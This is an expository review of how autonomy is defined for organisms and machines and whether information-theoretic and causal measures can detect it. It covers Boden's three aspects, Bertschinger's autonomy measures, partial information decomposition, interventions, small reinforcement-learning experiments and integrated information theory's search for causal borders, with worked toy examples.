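# Autonomy in Biological and Artificial Systems, and Whether Causal Analysis Can Identify It

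## What autonomy means and what a causal test of it must decide

Autonomy is self-determination by a system that is distinct from its environment. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, trace its use from the self-governing city-states of ancient Greece to the persons of modern philosophy, and then to organisms and robots. Several research groups now hold that autonomy shows in a system's pattern of causes and effects. On this view, someone who knew which parts of the system affect which others, and how strongly, could detect autonomy and perhaps measure it.

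A bacterium, a thermostat and a chess program all respond to their surroundings. The bacterium swims towards sugar, the thermostat switches on a heater when the room cools, and the chess program replies to its opponent's moves. An observer can identify an input, an internal process and an output in each, but whether each is autonomous depends on what autonomy means. Moreno and colleagues call autonomy the main feature of life, which supports counting the bacterium as autonomous. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote in 1995 that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has one overriding concern, what to do next, and that description fits all three.

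Franklin's remark comes from *Autonomy*, a survey by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), which found that the word is used for very different things. Some roboticists call a robot autonomous if it has no tether and carries its own power supply and computer. The loosest usage even covers a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars. Froese and colleagues group such uses under behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, and distinguish them from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether the system produces and maintains itself. They see a drawback in each, since almost any machine meets the behavioural criteria, while the constitutive criteria exclude nearly everything except organisms. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* contrasts the roboticists' sense, the independent performance of tasks, with the philosophers', the capacity to choose one's own goals. The ability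 to carry out tasks for long stretches without human input is best treated separately, as operational autonomy, since a machine can have it whatever its inner causal structure.

### Boden's three aspects

Much of the later work takes up an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) starts from two conflicting intuitions. The first is that a creature has less autonomy the more its environment determines what it does. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, had explained an ant's erratic path as a series of simple reactions to the terrain, and he thought much skilled human behaviour worked the same way. The second intuition came from builders of insect-like robots, who saw a machine controlled by an internal plan as a puppet. Boden resolved the conflict by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, with three separate aspects.

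The first of these is mediation by internal mechanisms. A response is direct if the current state of the outside world alone determines it, and indirect if the system's history also affects it. A simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature, responds directly. A swimming bacterium responds indirectly. It compares the sugar concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, so the same concentration can lead to different movements.

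Boden also held that a system has more autonomy if its own processes generated the mechanisms than if someone imposed them from outside. Her example was a simulation of flocking birds in which each bird follows three local rules: keep a minimum distance, match the neighbours' velocity, and move towards their centre. The flock divides round an obstacle and re-forms behind it, although none of the rules is about the flock as a whole. Learning from experience does not show that a system generated its own mechanisms, because a designer may have planned what it would learn. A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions clearly ranks low by this criterion, but one that acquired its rules by playing against itself is harder to place.

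The remaining aspect is self-modification, the extent to which a system can reflect on its directing mechanisms or selectively change them. Humans do this through conscious deliberation. A program that produces variants of its own rules and keeps the successful ones does it in a much more limited way, and Boden said that this process resembles biological evolution more than reflection. Moreno and colleagues object that nobody has a clear scale for self-modification. Many single-celled organisms repair and reshape themselves more readily than complex animals do, so ranking systems by self-modification could put a bacterium above a vertebrate.

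Fifteen years later, in *Autonomy*, Boden (2008) called the term a "buzz-word" and warned readers of a journal issue on the subject that clarifications of the term might not be consistent with one another.

### Constitutive and interactive autonomy

In the same issue, Moreno and colleagues proposed a different division, between constitutive and interactive processes. Constitutive processes produce the system and largely define what it is. The central example is the chemistry by which a cell makes its own components. Interactive processes control how the system interacts with its surroundings. Moreno and colleagues see constitutive processes as faster and more fundamental, but they hold that a living system needs both.

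Their example is the transport of ions across a cell's membrane. Without it the cell would suffer an osmotic crisis, so the cell needs this exchange with its surroundings to survive. Moving ions against a gradient takes work, which the cell can do only because it already has a chain of internal reactions to drive it. The transport therefore helps preserve the internal organisation it depends on.

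A candle flame lacks this arrangement, though after a small puff of air its temperature climbs back and the upward flow resumes. Moreno and colleagues count that as a mere reaction because the flame does not select among possible actions. They cite a stricter version of this point from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, for whom autonomy requires internal constraints that channel a process in one of several directions open to it. A tree's springing back after a gust does not qualify, because it only follows physical law.

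Writers on constitutive autonomy also disagree with Boden about whether autonomy comes in degrees. The biologist Francisco Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, with Humberto Maturana, held that self-production does not come in degrees. *What is Autonomy?* (Collier, 2002) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how the system and its interactions with the environment are organised.

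### Three questions about causes

These distinctions do not yet tell anyone what to measure. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, describe agents informally as autonomous systems that act on their environment to fulfil their goals, and complain that researchers have tended either to leave autonomy, action and goals out of account or to take them for granted. A causal test has to replace the informal words with statements about variables. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, sorted the available measures into three groups, and each group answers a different question:

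- Which elements belong to the system, and which to its environment? Albantakis calls this closure.
- How far does the system determine its own states? This is self-determination in the narrow sense.
- Do the system's actions start inside it, or do they merely pass on what came from outside? Albantakis calls this agency.

The answers can come apart. A clock in a sealed case determines its own next state almost completely and hardly acts on anything.

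Boden's notion of mediation is relevant to both self-determination and agency. Self-generation and self-modification are harder to fit into the scheme, because causal analysis usually takes a system's mechanisms as given and examines what they do. Albantakis acknowledges this limit for the small simulated agents on which she compared the measures. Their wiring evolves over generations but stays fixed during each agent's life, so they cannot be used to study self-generation or self-maintenance.

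### A system and its environment in one table

The measures share a common set-up. The system V consists of n variables, V₁ to Vₙ, and the environment E is everything else in the model. Each variable has a finite number of states, often just 0 and 1, and time advances in steps. The system's next state depends only on the present state of the system and of its environment, a condition that mathematicians call the Markov property. A table of transition probabilities then describes the system's dynamics in full:

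p(vₜ₊₁ | vₜ, eₜ)

The table has one row for every combination of a system state and an environment state, and each row gives the probability of every possible next state of the system. The table grows quickly with the number of variables, since nine two-state variables have 512 joint states.

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, use a model of yeast cell division in which each protein is either present (1) or absent (0). At the next step, a protein is present if its activating inputs minus its inhibiting inputs exceed a threshold, absent if they fall below it, and unchanged if they equal it. Marshall and colleagues also rule out influences between elements within a single step. Each element's next state is then independent of the others', given the whole previous state, so an analyst can build the system's transition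 table from the input-output rules of its elements.

Models of agents often divide variables into sensors that take their states from the environment, motors that act on it, and hidden units in between. A network is feed-forward if influence runs only from sensors through hidden units to motors, and recurrent if it contains loops, so that a unit's present state can affect its own later state. Usage differs on whether a loop from a unit directly back to itself is enough to make a network recurrent. Albantakis classes a network with only such loops as feed-forward.

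### Measuring in bits

Two variables, S for the system and E for the environment, are enough to show how the measures work. Suppose S follows one of two rules. A "copier" takes on the environment's current state at the next step, while a "holder" keeps its own state.

| System now | Environment now | Copier: probability that the next state is 1 | Holder: probability that the next state is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
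| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the environment keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and flips otherwise, then over a long run it spends half its time in each state, and so does the copier.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For an observer who knows nothing except that the copier is in each state half the time, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

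I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. If the copier is in state 1, the environment was in state 1 a step earlier and is probably still there, so the copier's next state will be 1 with probability 0.9. Those odds give an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the copier's present state carries about 0.53 bits of information about its next one. From the record of S alone, the copier appears to determine a good part of its own future.

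Conditional mutual information corrects the impression. It measures what X adds for an observer who already knows a further variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

When Z is the present environment, it fully determines the copier's next state, so the copier's present state adds 0 bits. The 0.53 bits came entirely from the persistence of the environment.

Conditioning can also raise the figure. Suppose S flips when E is 1 and stays the same when E is 0, and E is a fresh coin toss at every step. The present state of S alone then carries 0 bits of information about its next state, but it carries 1 bit when E is also known. Neither variable determines the next state alone. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, identify such joint effects as an unresolved problem because they can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

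### Observing and intervening

All these quantities can come from a record of what happened, but that record may leave out the cases that matter. If the environment never changes during a run and S starts in the same state as E, the copier and the holder produce identical records, in which S always equals E. The two rows of the table where their rules differ never occur, so observing the run for longer cannot distinguish the rules.

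An intervention will distinguish the copier from the holder. The experimenter sets S to 1 while E is 0 and looks at the next step. The copier drops back to 0, and the holder stays at 1. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(s) marks a state that someone has imposed rather than observed. With the environment that flips one time in ten, seeing the copier in state 1 means its next state will be 1 with probability 0.9. Setting the copier to 1 at a random moment leaves that probability at 0.5, because changing S does not affect E.

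The problem is worst when a system and its environment act on each other. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that an observed correlation then leaves it unclear which of them produced it. They define a causal measure that removes this ambiguity, provided the analyst already knows the interaction structure. Marshall and colleagues accordingly require that the transition probabilities come from experiments that manipulate the variables. The designer of a simulated network can read these probabilities from the program, but researchers studying a living cell have to do the experiments. Marshall and colleagues concede that suitable biological models are still sparse.

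### Why autonomy cannot mean isolation

Nothing in the environment affects the holder's next state. If autonomy meant isolation, a stuck switch would have more of it than any bacterium.

Living systems are open, and they need a constant flow of matter and energy to stay far from equilibrium. A cell cut off from its surroundings would soon stop working, and the ion transport described above is one of the exchanges it depends on. Collier notes that early accounts of autonomy, including autopoiesis, treated autonomous systems as closed to information, whereas later work starts from open systems. An acceptable criterion must therefore allow the environment to affect the system and still identify something that the system contributes.

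Openness also makes the border hard to find. Marshall and colleagues argue that because a cell and its surroundings constantly affect each other, a description of how states change over time cannot by itself separate the two. Bertschinger and colleagues started from a division between system and environment, but came to doubt that it was as harmless as it had seemed. Every variable has to be assigned to one side or the other before the analysis can begin, and the assignment can change the result. For example, the copier's next state comes entirely from outside if the border encloses only the copier, but nothing comes from outside if the border also encloses its environment.

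## How much of a system's next state comes from the system itself

Once every variable has been assigned to either the system or its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues set two conditions for autonomy. The environment's history must not fully determine what the system does next (non-heteronomy), and the system's own state must help determine it (self-determination). The copier meets neither condition. A device that ignored its surroundings and changed state at random would meet only the first.

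Let S and E stand for the present states of system and environment, and S′ for the system's next state. The measure is then a conditional mutual information:

A = I(S′;S | E history) = H(S′ | E history) − H(S′ | S, E history)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about S′ given the environment's history. It is 0 if that history fully determines S′. The second term is the uncertainty that remains given the system's present state as well, and it counts as chance. The difference between the two terms is how much knowing the system's present state reduces the uncertainty about S′.

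The analyst chooses how much of the environment's history to include. A₁ uses only the present environment state, A₂ uses the present and previous states, and so on. This numbering follows Albantakis, whereas the 2008 proposal starts from 0.

### When the environment is only an echo

A underestimates a system's autonomy when the system controls its environment. Suppose a robot alternates between two internal states and, at each step, switches a lamp on or off to match the state it is leaving. An observer who sees the lamp can work out the robot's present state and therefore its next one. Looking inside the robot wouldn't improve the prediction, so A is 0, although the robot determined both its own states and the lamp's.

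For a system in full control of its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use the plain mutual information between consecutive states:

A* = I(S′;S)

They prefer A when the system can't influence the environment and the two have no joint effects in which neither alone determines the next state. An earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues gave only the first condition. Most organisms change their surroundings without controlling them, so neither formula is reliable for them.

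Bertschinger and colleagues applied their measure to simple automata, to an agent moving in space, and to two cases where the border between system and environment is unclear. The first was the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that become live or dead depending on how many of their neighbours are live. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that re-forms one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so no fixed set of cells makes up the glider. The second was a model of autopoiesis that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974, in which simulated particles build a membrane around the catalyst that produces them. Both cases also raise the question of whether the system or its environment is responsible for an observed effect. A later preprint, *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), applies its own information measures of self-determination to the Game of Life.

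### Information flow and closure

Two further quantities describe the environment's side. The information flow from environment to system is what the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system's state:

J = I(S′;E | S)

If J is 0, the system is informationally closed. This happens trivially when the environment is unrelated to the system, but it can also happen because the system already carries the relevant information. For example, if an animal's internal clock tracks daylight, daylight is correlated with the animal's next state, but an observer who can read the clock learns nothing more about that state from looking at the sky.

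Non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, is meant to pick out the second kind. It is the information the environment carries about S′, minus the part that is still news once S is known:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E | S)

There is a simple link to the autonomy measures. The total information that system and environment together carry about S′ can be added up in two orders, with the system first or with the environment first:

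I(S′;S,E) = A* + J = I(S′;E) + A

Rearranging gives NTIC = A* − A. This equation uses one environment state. If a longer history is used, it must be the same in A and NTIC. The two autonomy measures therefore differ only in how they count information that is in both the system and the environment, and information that is available only from the two together.

### Some small systems

A few easily calculated cases show what the measures detect. In all but one row, the environment is a fair coin tossed again at every step.

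| System | A* | A | Information flow | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier: S′ = E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier, environment persists with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| S′ = S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-place memory, one environment state known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-place memory, two environment states known | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the copier, A is 0 in both environments, whereas A* picks up the persistence of the environment, as in the earlier example.

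XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The earlier system that flips when E is 1 follows this rule. Its state is informative only to an observer who also knows the coin, so A exceeds A* and NTIC is negative. Adding more of the coin's history doesn't reduce A, provided the observer doesn't know the system's starting state.

The two-place memory holds the last two coin tosses. At each step, the newest toss comes in and the older stored toss drops out. The memory's next state therefore consists of the present toss and the one before. An observer who knows only the present toss is missing one bit, which the system's present state supplies, so A₁ is 1. An observer who knows both tosses is missing nothing, so A₂ is 0. The two rows describe the same system and differ only in the length of the observer's record.

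The last row also shows why NTIC is a poor substitute for closure. NTIC is 1 bit there, even though a full bit of new information enters the system at every step. Albantakis similarly warns that a large NTIC does not ensure that the information flow from the environment is small.

### Is A counting anything but memory and noise?

In his own 2009 summary of the work, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. That relationship looks like a problem in the case of the two-place memory, whose 1 bit of "autonomy" was only an old coin toss that the observer had not recorded. For any memory of finite length, including enough of the environment's history removes from A everything the system has stored from outside.

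Albantakis argues that with a long enough history, A may capture only random noise inside the system's own units. Suppose the memory device instead tosses its own coin at each step and stores the last two results. No record of the environment, however long, contains those tosses, so A is 1 bit for any length of history. By this measure, the device is more autonomous than an animal that remembers where it found food.

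The same difficulty arises with her own simulated agents. Those that evolved on tasks requiring memory had about 1 bit of A, probably because they stored a fact about their surroundings.

Albantakis replies that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings, so the bit should not be discounted altogether, though there may be reasons to discount it for some purposes. The need for memory also pushes evolving agents to become more complex and integrated internally. Her point about immediate surroundings seems right for Boden's bacterium, which responds indirectly because it remembers the sugar concentration of a few seconds ago. But if the observer's record goes back those few seconds, that memory no longer adds to A.

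So there isn't one correct length of history, and a value of A means little without the length used to calculate it. A measures independence from the present environment when the length is short, and from the environment's whole history when it is long, which is a much stranger requirement for a living system.

### Dividing up the joint effect

The XOR system has 1 bit of A, but knowing S helps predict the next state only if E is also known. This raises the separate question of whether to attribute that bit to the system.

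One way to avoid deciding too early is to divide the total information about S′ into four parts, a method called partial information decomposition. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, and Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, both apply it to the autonomy measures. The parts are:

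- information that only the system carries (unique to S);
- information that only the environment carries (unique to E);
- information that either one would give by itself (shared);
- information that appears only when both are known (complementary, or synergistic).

The older quantities are then sums and differences:

A* = unique to S + shared

A = unique to S + complementary

J = unique to E + complementary

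NTIC = shared − complementary

In the XOR system, the whole bit of information is complementary. For the copier in a persistent environment, 0.53 bits are shared and 0.47 bits are unique to the environment. The system contributes no unique information in either case.

Ingel and colleagues suspect that autonomy has more to do with information found only in the system than with any information that requires looking inside it. That would favour the unique part over A, though they leave the choice open. Krakauer and colleagues keep the complementary part, because an organism that regulates itself through constant exchange with its surroundings may owe much of its persistence to such joint effects. I(S′;S | E) cannot be used to settle this disagreement because it adds the two parts together.

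Another weakness of the decomposition is that its three equations, one for the total and one for each source alone, can't determine its four unknown parts, so one part needs its own definition. Researchers have proposed many definitions, but none is generally accepted. The simple cases above avoid this problem because some of the sums are 0 and no part can be negative.

### Two systems with the same record

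All of this assumes that the analyst knows the system's true transition probabilities. A record of ordinary behaviour may not be enough to determine them, as the example of the copier and the holder showed. Nothing changed during the run in that example, but the same problem can arise in systems that change at every step.

Take two systems, X and Y, each with one system variable and one environment variable. X is the robot with the lamp:

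- In X, S′ = not S and E′ = S.
- In Y, S′ = E and E′ = not E.

In X the system alternates by itself and the environment follows, while in Y the roles are reversed. After the first step both produce the same sequence, in which S alternates between 0 and 1 and E is always the opposite of S. If the starting phase is random, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at any moment, and its present state fully predicts its next one, so A* is 1 bit in both. The environment's present state also fully predicts the system's next state, so A is 0 in both.

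| S now | E now | Next S in X | Next S in Y | Occurs in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

A* is the right measure for X, because the system controls its environment, and A is the right measure for Y, because the environment controls the system. The rules disagree only in the rows that never occur, so an analyst who has only the record can't tell which situation holds, and has to know already what causes what to choose between the two formulas.

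Y is also informationally closed (J is 0 and NTIC is 1 bit), although every one of its states comes from outside. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that closure requires only that the system's state already predict whatever influence the environment has, not that the system be causally independent.

To tell X from Y, the experimenter sets S by tossing a coin, leaves E alone, and observes the next state of S. In X, the next state is always the opposite of the imposed one, so the two states share 1 bit of information. In Y, the next state follows E and is unrelated to the imposed one, so they share 0 bits.

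The causal version of A*, as Albantakis describes it, uses this experiment. The experimenter imposes states on the system with the same frequencies as in normal operation, then calculates the mutual information between the imposed state and the next one. Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of A similarly. Both causal measures equal 1 bit for X and 0 for Y, so there is no need to choose between A and A*.

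Effective information differs in one respect. It gives every possible state of the system the same weight, however often the system visits it:

EI = (1/N) Σₛ D( p(S′ | do(s)) ‖ p̂(S′) )

Here N is the number of states the system can be in, and p̂(S′) is the average of the distributions p(S′ | do(s)) over all of them. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution departs from another:

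D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

In X, imposing 0 makes the next state 1 with probability 1, while the average over both settings gives state 1 a probability of 0.5. The divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and it is the same for imposing 1, so EI is 1 bit. In Y, the imposed state does not affect the next state, so each distribution equals the average and EI is 0.

The weighting can greatly change the result. Suppose that one in a hundred switches starts at 1, the rest start at 0, and none ever changes state. Imposing states with those frequencies gives only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every switch is at 0 and there is little to predict. EI, which weights both states equally, is 1 bit for the same switches. Albantakis favours equal weighting because it removes the effect of the system's particular environment. But it also counts rare states, and even states the system would never enter,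 as much as common ones. Whether that is a fault depends on whether autonomy is a property of a mechanism or of the states the system actually goes through.

Intervention does not resolve the XOR case. If the experimenter sets S at random, the result is 0 bits when she does not look at the coin and 1 bit when she does, so she has two answers even though she knows the rule completely. The causal measures can show which side is driving the other, but not how to assign credit for a joint effect.

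### Agents that learn

In 2022, Ingel and colleagues tried the measures on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The experiments were very small and are best read as an early test of whether the measures give sensible values.

In the first, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid. Food appeared in the corners and could vanish before the agent arrived. The agent gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. The training method gave the agent no obvious internal state, so the researchers had to define one. They first used the agent's location, but the results were hard to interpret, so they switched to the set of corners it was heading towards.

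Ingel and colleagues treated A* as the suitable measure because eating the food changed the environment. Shared information rose with training, as the agent's destination came to match the position of the food. The autonomy measures fell towards the end of training. When food seldom vanished, the best policy was always to go after it, and the information unique to the agent ended at 0, as it would for a system that copies its environment. The researchers suggest that optimal behaviour is more restrictive and so leaves less room for autonomy than the less skilled behaviour that preceded it.

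In the second experiment, the agent needed memory because it had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1, which the environment hid for some of the rounds. The agent was a small neural network with a 32-unit memory module. It could not influence the pattern, so A was the suitable measure. The researchers varied the probability of hiding from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained 30 agents at each setting.

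A made up a small part of the total information about the memory's next state when the pattern was mostly visible, and the dominant part when it was mostly hidden. A's share rose almost steadily with the probability of hiding, even though A itself fell, because the total fell faster. This is a reason to be cautious about saying that one agent has "more autonomy" than another.

They also disturbed what the agents saw by swapping a visible symbol for the other one with probability 0.2. Where hiding had been common, agents with more unique information in the original environment tended to do better in the disturbed one, which is some evidence that the measure tracks reliance on memory. A second disturbance, which replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2, was less informative. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and went back to the old one when they could not.

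The earlier examples reveal two limits of this experiment. The researchers conditioned on only one environment state, so anything an agent remembered from further back could count towards A, as it did in the two-place memory. That is suitable for studying reliance on memory but less informative about long-run independence from the environment. They also disturbed the observations and the pattern but did not set the agents' memories to chosen values, so the experiment was not the kind of intervention that separates X from Y.

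Estimation was also difficult. The researchers sorted the memory's continuous values into 15 bins to get usable frequencies from 600 time steps. Ingel and colleagues note that an alternative measure proposed by Anil Seth in 2010 is easier to estimate. It uses Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves a regression forecast of another.

### Searching for individuals

The analysis so far has taken the border between a system and its environment as given. Krakauer and colleagues use the same quantities to look for that border. They want to find biological individuals without starting from membranes, genes or reproduction, since ant colonies and viruses fit those criteria badly. Ideally, visitors to an unfamiliar planet could find the individuals from measurements taken over time, without knowing what kind of life to expect.

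Their proposal is that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality then comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others. They distinguish three forms, each with a quantity that is already familiar:

- organismal individuality, measured by A*;
- colonial individuality, measured by A;
- environmentally determined individuality, measured by the information flow J.

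An organism scores high on the first measure if it carries information of its own and shares much information with its environment, through adaptation or learning. A colony of microbes may share little information with its environment and persist through continuing interaction with it. A fluid vortex sustained by an outside temperature gradient falls under the third measure.

The biological labels are less secure than the mathematics. The preprint version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), assigned a high A to organisms and a high A* − A to colonies, on the grounds that colonies involve complex joint effects with the environment. But joint effects lower A* − A, as the XOR system shows and as the preprint says a few pages earlier. The 2020 paper assigns colonies to A, which fits the formulas better. This history makes it hard to say how much the biological labels add.

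To see how the forms shade into each other, Krakauer and colleagues worked through a model with one system variable s and one environment variable e, each either −1 or +1. The probability of the system's next state s′ is

p(s′ | s, e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)))

The number α sets how strongly the system depends on its own previous state, β how strongly it depends on the environment, and γ how strongly it depends on the two in combination, while δ is a constant bias. The product se is +1 when s and e agree and −1 when they differ, so γ introduces an effect like XOR.

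With a random environment and γ at 0, organismal and colonial individuality were hard to tell apart. Raising γ increased the colonial score and lowered the organismal score, which persisted only where α was high. When Krakauer and colleagues gave the environment a memory of its own, a system that depended strongly on the environment had a high A* but low A and J. They describe this as the system adapting to its environment and internalising the flow of information. But the copier in a persistent environment, which nobody would call well adapted, shows a milder form of the same pattern.

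#### Widening the border

The search itself compares different borders. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains, n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways of dividing them into a system and an environment, with neither left empty. For nine variables that makes 510. One can start with a small system, move a variable across from the environment, and recalculate. If ΔS is the part that moves and E₋ is the environment that remains, the information flow changes to

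J(new) = J − I(S′;ΔS | S) + I(ΔS′;E₋ | S, ΔS, S′)

The subtracted term is the flow that used to cross the system's boundary and is now internal. The added term is the flow into the new element, which used to happen outside the system. The wider system is more closed than the original if the subtracted term is larger than the added term.

The 2014 preprint proposed widening the system's border as long as each addition made the system's future easier to predict from the system itself, and stopping when a further addition made no difference. Adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system should improve the prediction, but adding a second animal's limbs should not.

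Both versions of the paper prove that A and A* never fall when the system grows. Suppose two unconnected variables each alternate between 0 and 1, each from its own random starting phase. Each has an A* of 1 bit, and the pair has an A* of 2 bits, because the second variable adds its own predictability even though it is unrelated to the first. In 2020 Krakauer and colleagues conceded that the two measures are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They wrote that detecting those boundaries would require penalizing the size of the system.

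In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) simulated an ecosystem in which the fitness of each species depends on the populations of the others. They scored groups of species by how well a group's past population predicts its future one, and divided the score by the size of the group to penalize larger groups. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate.

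At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher for their size than single species, and the best size was five or six. At a mutation rate of 0.04, the best size was three. Just above that rate, single species scored highest, and beyond about 0.05 no stable populations remained. Nothing in the model's rules refers to groups, so the higher scores come from the interactions among species. Rajpal and colleagues found the same higher-order organisation with versions of the score that account for the environment.

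Researchers have begun to apply similar categories to real cells. *Community First Theory* (2026) sorts genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, by whether they are coupled to others, informationally closed or independent. Communities differed in which of these states their cells were in, and this difference affected how faithfully cells passed on their ways of moving from one generation to the next.

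Dividing by size removes the automatic advantage of large systems, but the two unconnected alternators still score 1 bit per variable whether they are treated as one system or two. The adjusted score therefore can't be used to decide between these treatments. Albantakis finds the same problem in the measures of informational closure, which may give similar results for a collection of independent modules and for a system that forms one whole.

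## Finding a system's causal borders

Two variables that alternate independently have an A* of 2 bits, and so do two elements that copy each other, provided their starting states are random. The pairs differ only in their connections, so an analyst has to interfere with the connections to tell them apart. If she replaces everything that passes between two parts of a set with noise, and the set's present state still determines as much as before, she has no reason to treat the parts as one system.

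Integrated information theory (IIT) uses this test to search for a system's borders. IIT is a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, and its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out the third version of the theory, IIT 3.0. Marshall and colleagues used its formulas in 2017 to look for autonomy in the yeast model.

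The search for autonomy doesn't depend on the theory's claim about consciousness. The calculation takes a table of transition probabilities and assigns numbers to sets of elements. Someone who thinks the theory is false can still accept those numbers as a description of the network. The critical review *Integrated information theory* (2026) stresses that even within the theory, the algorithm is only a means of calculating quantities related to experience.

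### From a transition table to a border

The transition probabilities must come from interventions, for the reasons already given. The analyst picks a candidate set of elements, treats everything else as environment, and holds the environment in its current state throughout. This settles the earlier XOR case by convention. With the coin held at 0 or 1, the system's present state fully determines its next one, so the analyst attributes the whole bit to the system. Fixing the environment also means that a loop through it does not count as a connection within the set.

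The next step is to work out what the present state implies about the past and the future. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both its inputs were on one step earlier. If the gate is on, only one of the four equally likely input states is possible, which gives 2 bits of information about the past. If it is off, three remain possible, which gives only about 0.42 bits. IIT calculates a separate value for each state, whereas A* and effective information average over states.

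The analyst does this for every group of elements in the set. Let Y be such a group, in its present state y, and let Z be the elements whose past or future states it constrains, which IIT calls its purview. In the form used in 2017, the probabilities of Z's next and previous states are

p_effect(z | y) = (1/K₁) ∏ᵢ Σ p(zᵢ | do(y), do(yᶜ))

p_cause(z | y) = (1/K₂) ∏ᵢ [ Σ p(yᵢ | do(z), do(zᶜ)) / Σ p(yᵢ | do(s)) ]

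The effect formula takes a product over the individual elements of Z. It sums over every state of yᶜ, the elements of the set outside Y, to average out their influence. The cause formula gives the probability of each past state of Z, based on how probable that state would have made the present state of Y. Its upper sum is over the states of zᶜ, the elements outside Z, and its lower sum is over all states s of the whole set. K₁ and K₂ make the probabilities add up to 1.

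To find out whether the group acts as one, the analyst divides Y and Z in two, lets each portion of Y constrain only its own portion of Z, and measures how far the probabilities shift:

φ_effect = max over Z of [ min over cuts of D(p_effect, p_effect after the cut) ]

φ_cause has the same form, and φ is the smaller of the two. D is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The minimum finds the least damaging cut, and the maximum finds the purview where even that cut does the most damage. A group with φ above 0 is an irreducible mechanism.

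Suppose two elements, A and B, copy each other. A determines B's next state. Without the connection, B would be equally likely to be 0 or 1. The connection shifts half the probability from one state to the other, a distance of 1, so φ for A is 0.5. The same holds for B. Together, however, A and B have a φ of 0, because dividing them into "A acts on B" and "B acts on A" loses nothing. When an element takes the XOR of two others, neither input alone changes the probabilities for its next state, but the two together determine it, so any cut changes their joint effect. To count as a mechanism, the two inputs must also have an irreducible cause.

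Φ applies the same test to the candidate set as a whole. Let C be the set's cause-effect structure, which lists all its irreducible mechanisms with their probabilities and φ values. The analyst splits the set into two parts, replaces the connections from one part to the other with noise, and draws up the list again:

Φ = min over cuts of D(C, C after the cut)

Cutting A's connection to B removes both mechanisms of the copying pair, since A no longer has an effect within the set and B no longer has a cause. The pair therefore has a Φ above 0, although its φ as a group was 0.

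All of this must be repeated for every candidate set, and even a system of eight elements has 255 of them. A set is a local maximum of Φ if it has a higher Φ than slightly smaller and slightly larger sets. Marshall and colleagues treat the edge of such a set as a causal border. These borders can be nested, as three are in the yeast model.

### Why one-way systems score zero

A simplified count in bits, which is not Φ, can illustrate the search. It measures how much information a set's present state carries about its next state when all present states are equally likely, and how much of that information the least damaging one-way cut destroys.

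| Set | Bits carried | Bits lost to the least damaging cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | 2 | 1 |
| A and B copy each other, and C copies B | 2 | 0 |
| One-way chain: B copies A, and C copies B | 2 | 0 |
| Two unconnected alternators | 2 | 0 |

In the copying pair, replacing either connection with noise loses 1 bit. Adding C leaves the total at 2 bits, because C always ends up in the same state as A. C also sends nothing back to the pair, so a cut from C to the pair loses no information. The border therefore encloses A and B but not C. The two alternators can be separated without losing any information, so no border encloses them both.

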